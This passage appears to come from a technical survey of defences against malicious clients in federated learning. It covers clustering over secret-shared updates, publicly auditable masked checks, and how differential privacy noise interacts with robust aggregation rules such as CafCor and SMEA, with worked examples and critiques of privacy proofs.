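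Another gap in the published direction test is that it would accept a model pointing in exactly the opposite direction. The test uses a squared condition like the one in Lesaignoux and colleagues' proofs about the server, but leaves out their sign check. The limit on distance would have to reject such a model.

### Letting outsiders check the rejections

*Enabling Privacy-Preserving and Publicly Auditable Federated Learning* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that hides updates from the customers who use the finished model, but not from the server. The server reads every update and rejects any that points away from the one it calculates itself from a small clean dataset. It then puts masked records on a blockchain so that customers can check the rejections without seeing the updates.

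The server multiplies each number in the client's update by one mask and the matching number in its own update by another. It chooses each pair of masks so that their product is the same positive value. Suppose the client's update is (0.5, −0.2) and the server's is (0.4, 0.3). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14, which is positive, so the client passes. With masks of (3, −3) for the client's update and (2, −2) for the server's, the ledger shows (1.5, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). The same calculation gives 0.84, which is six times as large but still positive, so an outsider can confirm that the client passed.

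These masks leak more than Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. In each round, a client's masks all have the same size and differ only in sign. The published 1.5 and 0.6 therefore have the same ratio as the original 0.5 and 0.2, so anyone can compare the relative sizes of the update's numbers. Comparing signs with the server's record also shows where the client and server agreed. In the output layer, this could reveal something about the client's labels, and the blockchain would keep that evidence permanently.

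### Splitting the work between servers

Several servers can run a clustering method together without any of them reading an update. *SecureFed* (2025) describes ELSA, which divides trust between two servers that must not collude. FLEDGE's two smart contracts depend on the same assumption. Bhaskar and colleagues describe PEAR, which calculates similarities between encrypted updates and uses those similarities as weights.

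MUDGUARD uses at least three servers and keeps only the sign of each number in an update, written as 1 or 0. A client splits each bit into random pieces, one per server, so that no single piece reveals the bit. With three servers, a 1 might become 1, 1, 1 and a 0 might become 1, 0, 1, because an odd number of 1s means 1 and an even number means 0.

To compare these two bits, each server checks whether its own two pieces differ. The answers are 0, 1, 0, and the odd number of 1s means the original bits differ. The servers repeat this for every position and pair of clients without revealing the results. They reveal only which clients are close enough to belong together, then cluster the clients and give each cluster its own averaged model.

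Because MUDGUARD doesn't identify which cluster is malicious, honest clients can get a good model even when they are outnumbered, as long as the clustering separates them from the attackers. In tests with 60% of clients inverting their labels, MUDGUARD correctly grouped 92% to 97% of both honest and malicious clients across three image datasets. FLAME, an earlier clustering method, correctly grouped 61% to 74%. On images of digits, honest clients' models reached 97.4% accuracy, compared with 97.7% when they trained without attackers.

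These results are strong evidence that clustering can protect honest clients from a majority with inverted labels. They don't provide a basis for fines, because the system never identifies which cluster is malicious. An honest outlier may fit no cluster and gain nothing from the others' data. If a cluster contains only one honest client, the attackers in it can subtract their own updates from the cluster's total to find the honest client's update, so MUDGUARD also adds noise.

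Splitting the work takes far less time and less data than the proofs in *No Vandalism*. At the rates above, those proofs would need about 15 hours and 22 GB per round for a model with 11 million parameters. For ResNet-18, an image network of about that size, Wang and colleagues report about 48 seconds and 5.9 GB per round when servers may cheat, compared with 24 seconds and 758 MB for ordinary federated learning. If all the servers can be trusted to follow the protocol, the extra work takes about 1.3 seconds and 35 MB.

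### The privacy cost of each method

| Method | What it reveals about a client | Whom the client has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| FedGT with groups of four | Totals that include its update, and the chance that it is malicious | At least one other group member not to help the server |
| Proof of size or direction | Whether its update passes, or how many layers pass | The server to choose a fair rule |
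| MUDGUARD | Which other clients have similar updates | More than half of the servers |

In a group of four, three members colluding with the server can work out the fourth member's update. If all 15 clients were in one group, 14 would have to collude. Smaller groups also expose more about patients, because a server that can recover label counts from an averaged update would obtain the combined diagnosis counts for four hospitals instead of 15.

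A yes-or-no answer reveals less at once, but a dishonest server might still learn about a client's data by choosing what to check. If a scheme compares an update's direction with a vector that the server supplies, the server could supply one that is zero everywhere except at the output layer's constant term for "diabetic". After one training step, an update can pass only if the client has labelled at least one patient diabetic. The designs above assume that the server follows the protocol. *No Vandalism* also reduces this risk by using the previous global model, which clients already have, as the reference.

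MUDGUARD reveals the least about the updates themselves, but a hospital federation would have to find at least three independent operators to run the servers. If one company ran them all, it could reassemble the pieces of every update and read it.

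## Does differential privacy make malicious clients harder to stop?

The answer depends mainly on who adds the noise. If a trusted server caps the size of every update and adds noise to the total, differential privacy also limits how much any one client can change the model. If each client adds noise to its own update, honest updates vary more, which makes updates computed from false labels harder to distinguish.

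### Who adds the noise, and what it protects

Under central differential privacy, clients trust the server with their updates. The server clips each update to a maximum length, as in norm bounding, then sums the updates and adds noise to the total. Under local differential privacy, clients don't trust the server, so each client adds enough noise to protect its own data before sending its update.

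Local noise reduces accuracy more than noise added by a trusted server. Suppose 100 clients send updates for a single weight, and noise with a standard deviation of 5 is enough to hide one client's update. A trusted server adds this noise once to the total and divides by 100, so the noise in the average has a standard deviation of 0.05. If every client adds its own noise, the standard deviation is 5/√100 = 0.5, ten times as much.

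Local noise also makes false labels harder to detect. If honest clients' updates are +1 and inverters' are −1, noise of this size flips the sign of 42% of the updates in each group. A trusted server can compare the updates before it adds noise, but the noise must then also hide each client's influence on the comparison, because one client's data could change which other clients the server excludes.

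Differential privacy can protect single records or whole clients. Client-level protection needs more noise, because a hospital's whole dataset affects its update far more than one patient's record does.

### How privacy limits a malicious client

Client-level privacy with parameter ε means that changing one client's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Changing m clients' data can multiply it by at most e^(mε), which gives a guarantee against malicious clients:

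Pr[error with m malicious clients] ≤ e^(mε) · Pr[error with none]

Suppose that, when all clients are honest, 10% of training runs produce a model that misdiagnoses a certain patient. The runs differ only in their random choices, including the noise. The table shows how high this percentage can get with malicious clients.

| Malicious clients | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 16% | 27% |
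| 2 | 12% | 27% | 74% |
| 3 | 13% | 45% | no limit |
| 5 | 16% | no limit | no limit |

If the server does the clipping and adds the noise, the differential privacy guarantee covers both false labels and crafted updates, and the server doesn't have to identify the malicious clients. If clients do the clipping and add the noise themselves, a malicious client that crafts its own updates can skip both steps.

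Record-level privacy gives much weaker protection, because every false label counts separately. If ε is 0.05 per record and a clinic falsifies 100 labels, the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. This is useless for an error rate of 10%, because the resulting upper limit is above 100%.

The limit applies equally to honest clients, so a model with strong client-level privacy can't learn much from information that only one client has. If only one hospital treats a certain disease, and a model trained without its data would recognise a given case in 10% of runs, then at an ε of 0.5 the hospital's data can raise that to at most 16%.

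### How BlockFLow's noise hides inverted labels

BlockFLow uses local noise with record-level protection. Each client adds a random number to every weight of its model, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale

2 / (d · α · ε)

where d is the number of records and α sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the weights small. In the census tests with 50 clients, d was about 651, α was 1 and ε was 0.01, so the scale was 2/(651 × 1 × 0.01) = 0.31.

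This is large compared with the weights. If the penalty applies to the average loss, a fully trained logistic regression with an α of 1 satisfies

wⱼ = (1/d) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) · xᵢⱼ

where yᵢ is the label, pᵢ the prediction and xᵢⱼ the value of feature j in record i. The difference between label and prediction is always less than 1. The weight for a yes-or-no feature that applies to a tenth of the records must therefore lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

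A client that inverts its labels gets the opposite weight, so its weight differs from an honest client's by at most 0.2. With noise of scale 0.31, at least 36% of honest clients would send that weight with the wrong sign.

Combining many weights makes honest and malicious clients easier to tell apart. If 20 weights have a size of 0.1 and the rest are zero, someone who knew the correct honest model could classify a noisy model as honest or inverted with an error rate of about 15%. Real judges don't know the correct model, but they can test the noisy one on their own data. This may explain why malicious clients still scored lower on average in the tests by Mugunthan and colleagues.

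The noise harms the shared model less than it harms detection, because averaging 50 models equally reduces the noise's standard deviation from 0.43 to 0.06 per weight. If a fifth of the clients invert their labels, a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.06 in the average, which is about as large as the remaining noise.

BlockFLow's payments also give clients a reason to leave the noise out. A client that skips it submits a better model and can earn a higher score, but its patients have less privacy. Mugunthan and colleagues describe no check that clients have added their noise.

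Noise can hide free-riders too. In the ledger-based design by Ma and colleagues, each client chooses its own privacy level and adds noise accordingly. A lazy client can copy someone else's model and disguise the copy with more noise. Each client therefore adds a long secret pattern to its own model and searches the other models for it. This can expose copying but not a client that trains its own model on false labels.

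### Does the privacy proof cover BlockFLow?

BlockFLow takes its noise formula from Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*. They prove that changing one of n records moves the trained weights by a straight-line distance of at most 2/(nλ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. The proof requires each record's feature vector to have a length of at most 1.

BlockFLow adds separate Laplace noise to each weight, whereas Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's proof uses a single noise vector with a random direction and a random length. Separate Laplace noise has to cover the sum of the changes to all the weights, which for k weights can be √k times the straight-line distance. The average length of Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's noise grows in proportion to k. With 105 weights and BlockFLow's settings, it would be 32, while the typical length of BlockFLow's noise is about 4.5.

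The figure of 105 comes from *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2011), which prepared the same census data for a similar test and scaled every record to a length of at most 1. Mugunthan and colleagues report scaling each feature to between 0 and 1 but don't mention scaling whole records. With 14 attributes in the original data, a record's length could reach √14, or about 3.7. BlockFLow's clients also kept back 20% of their records for validation, so they trained on only about 521.

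The table applies these corrections one after another. The last row adds up epsilon over ten rounds, because each round releases a new model based on the same records.

| Correction | Epsilon that the proof supports |
|---|---|
| None (one round, as stated) | 0.01 |
| Separate noise on 105 weights | 0.10 |
| Records up to 3.7 long | 0.38 |
| Training on 521 records, if d is 651 | 0.48 |
| Ten rounds | 4.8 |

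Even without the other corrections, ten rounds would raise epsilon from 0.01 to 0.1. The table gives upper limits, so the models may reveal less than it suggests. The table also leaves out the unprotected test scores, which can leak more.

The proof also requires a model to have reached the exact minimum of its training objective, but BlockFLow's clients train until a deadline. If they did reach the minimum, they would arrive at the same weights in every round, because the objective has only one minimum. Later rounds would then add only fresh noise, which an observer could partly remove by averaging a client's models across rounds.

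BlockFLow's penalty may also have been so strong that its models contained little information. In tests by Chaudhuri and colleagues, a penalty of about 0.03 gave even a classifier without noise an error rate of 24.8%, no better than always predicting a low income. BlockFLow's penalty of 1 is more than twice as strong, even after allowing for its longer records.

Alternatively, its software may have applied the penalty to the sum of the losses instead of their average. An α of 1 would then correspond to a λ of 1/n, and the formula would require a noise scale of 2/0.01 = 200. Mugunthan and colleagues do not say which version they used.

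Training an accurate model on a small dataset with strong privacy is difficult in any case. Chaudhuri and colleagues trained on about 45,000 census records held in one place and had an error rate of 15.3% without noise. With an ε of 0.1, the error rate was 21.6% when they added noise to the training objective and 24.0% when they added it to the finished model. A BlockFLow client has about a seventieth as many records and uses an ε a tenth as large.

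### Privacy noise and robust rules

Robust rules work by looking for updates that differ from the rest, so noise weakens them even if the average could absorb it. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, studied clients that each add noise to protect their records from a curious server. Their analysis uses a condition that is sufficient for a robust rule to work:

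√(V + 8d · C² · ln(1.25/δ) / (ε²b²)) / ‖g‖ ≤ κ

Here V is the natural variance of honest gradients, d is now the number of weights, C is the maximum length of a gradient and g is the true gradient. The batch size b is the number of records a client uses in one step. The form of privacy used here adds a small allowance δ to the limit on each probability. The constant κ depends on the rule and falls as the share of malicious clients rises.

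The noise on each weight shrinks in proportion to 1/b, where b is the batch size, because one record matters less in a larger batch. But the length of the whole noise vector grows with √d, where d is the number of weights, so a model with 100 times as many weights needs batches ten times as large. For ResNet-50, an image network with 25.6 million weights, Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that each client would need more than 5,000 records per step.

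The experiment used a model with only 69 weights that recognises phishing websites. Five of 11 clients sent crafted updates, and the server averaged the six updates that lay closest together. With 50 records per batch, training withstood the attack or the privacy noise alone, but the two together clearly weakened it. With 500 records per batch, it withstood both together.

The formula is consistent with this result. For the settings in the test, the condition requires b × ε to be at least about 208. A batch of 50 can't meet it with any ε below 1, and a batch of 500 meets it only if ε is above about 0.42. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a rule may still work when it isn't met. Guerraoui and colleagues call the conflict an antagonism rather than a strict impossibility.

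### The price of privacy and robustness together

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, worked out the lowest error that any method can guarantee when it has to protect records from the server and also withstand f malicious clients out of n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

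where m is the number of records per client, d the number of weights and G the heterogeneity of honest clients' data. They prove this limit for small values of epsilon. The last column below gives the size of each term for ten hospitals, one of them malicious, with 1,000 records each, 100 weights and an epsilon of 0.02.

| Term | What causes it | What reduces it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| d / (ε²nm²) | Privacy alone | More records, more clients or a larger epsilon | 0.025 |
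| (f/n) / (ε²m²) | Privacy and malicious clients together | More records, a larger epsilon or a smaller share of malicious clients | 0.00025 |
| (f/n) · G² | Malicious clients alone | A smaller share of malicious clients or more similar data | 0.1 × G² |

The combined error is small here because the model has many more weights than the federation has malicious clients, but this requires a suitable robust rule. The guarantee for the coordinate-wise median multiplies the middle term by the number of weights, which raises it to 0.025, as much as the error from privacy alone.

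Adding records or reducing noise doesn't shrink the last term, which reflects how hard it is to tell honest outliers from malicious clients. The proof for the combined term uses malicious clients that follow the protocol on false data, so clients don't need to send crafted updates to produce that term.

Allouah and colleagues also designed a rule, SMEA, that comes close to this limit for a broad class of problems. It measures how much each possible group of n − f updates varies in the direction where its updates differ most, then averages the group with the smallest such variation. The number of groups rises from 35 with seven clients, three of them malicious, to about 17 trillion with 100 clients, ten of them malicious.

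In one experiment, three of seven clients inverted every label while training a phishing detector with 69 weights. Honest clients added noise in each of 400 steps, for a total epsilon of 1.14, 0.32 or 0.19. Across the attacks tested, accuracy was around 80% at the two larger epsilon values and around 75% at the smallest. Under label inversion, the training loss came close to that of private training without attackers.

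Momentum, the running average that also helps against small crafted updates, helped make this possible. The newest noisy gradient made up only 1% of each client's average. Once training has run for a while, such an average has about 7% of the noise of a single gradient.

The test is direct evidence that a server can withstand a large minority of clients who invert labels under fairly strict privacy. But the model was tiny, and the test measured accuracy, not whether the server could identify those clients.

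### Noise that cancels between clients

Clients that don't trust the server can avoid much of the cost of local noise if they share secrets with one another. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, describe a method called CafCor. Before training, each pair of clients agrees on a secret seed from which both can generate the same random numbers. Each step then works as follows:

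1. Each client clips its gradient. For every other client, it generates noise from their shared seed, which one of the pair adds and the other subtracts.
2. It may also add a little noise of its own, then sends the server a running average of the result.
3. The server finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most and reduces the weight of those that contribute most to this variation. It repeats this until the total weight falls below n − 2f.
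4. It uses the weighted average that had the smallest variation.

Secure aggregation also uses random numbers that cancel, but those hide each update completely. CafCor adds only enough noise for differential privacy, so the server can still compare the noisy updates.

The noise doesn't fully cancel if the server excludes a malicious client, because the noise that honest clients share with it remains in the total. A malicious client can also give its seeds to the server, which can then remove the noise that client shares with honest clients. Even if every malicious client does this, each honest client's own noise still protects it.

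The table compares the guaranteed errors under client-level privacy, leaving out constants, logarithms and heterogeneity. The last column assumes 100 clients, five of them malicious in the CafCor row and none in the others.

| Method | Error grows in proportion to | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Local noise | d / (nε²) | 100 |
| CafCor | (f + 1)d / (n²ε²) | 6 |
| Central noise | d / (n²ε²) | 1 |

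The choice of robust aggregation rule matters as much as the noise. If the server used the trimmed mean in CafCor, the error would grow with fd/(nε²), which is 500 on the same scale. That is larger than the error from local noise without attackers.

In tests with 100 clients, five of which sent crafted updates, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on clothing. Without attackers, ordinary training did equally well with central noise but struggled to exceed 30% with local noise. When the malicious clients gave their seeds to the server, CafCor's accuracy on digits fell by eight points.

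These tests used a very weak form of client-level privacy, with an epsilon between 26 and 40. At 26.4, changing one client's data could multiply the probability of an outcome by up to about 290 billion. The formal guarantee therefore puts almost no limit on what an observer could learn and no useful limit on a malicious client's influence.

Allouah and colleagues tested label flipping separately, with central noise and record-level privacy. Five of 15 clients were malicious in the digits test, where data differed moderately between honest clients, and three of 13 were malicious in the clothing test, where it differed strongly. CafCor's rule reached about 90% accuracy, almost the same as training without attackers. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached just above 50% at best. Multi-Krum matched CafCor's rule on clothing but did much worse on digits.

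All the rules in this comparison had the same epsilon, 13.7, so the choice of rule explains the gap. Still, that epsilon gives weak privacy, since it allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by about 890,000. The phishing test had much stricter privacy, but its model had only 69 weights, compared with 431,080 in the image network. So neither experiment shows that a large model can withstand false labels under strict privacy.
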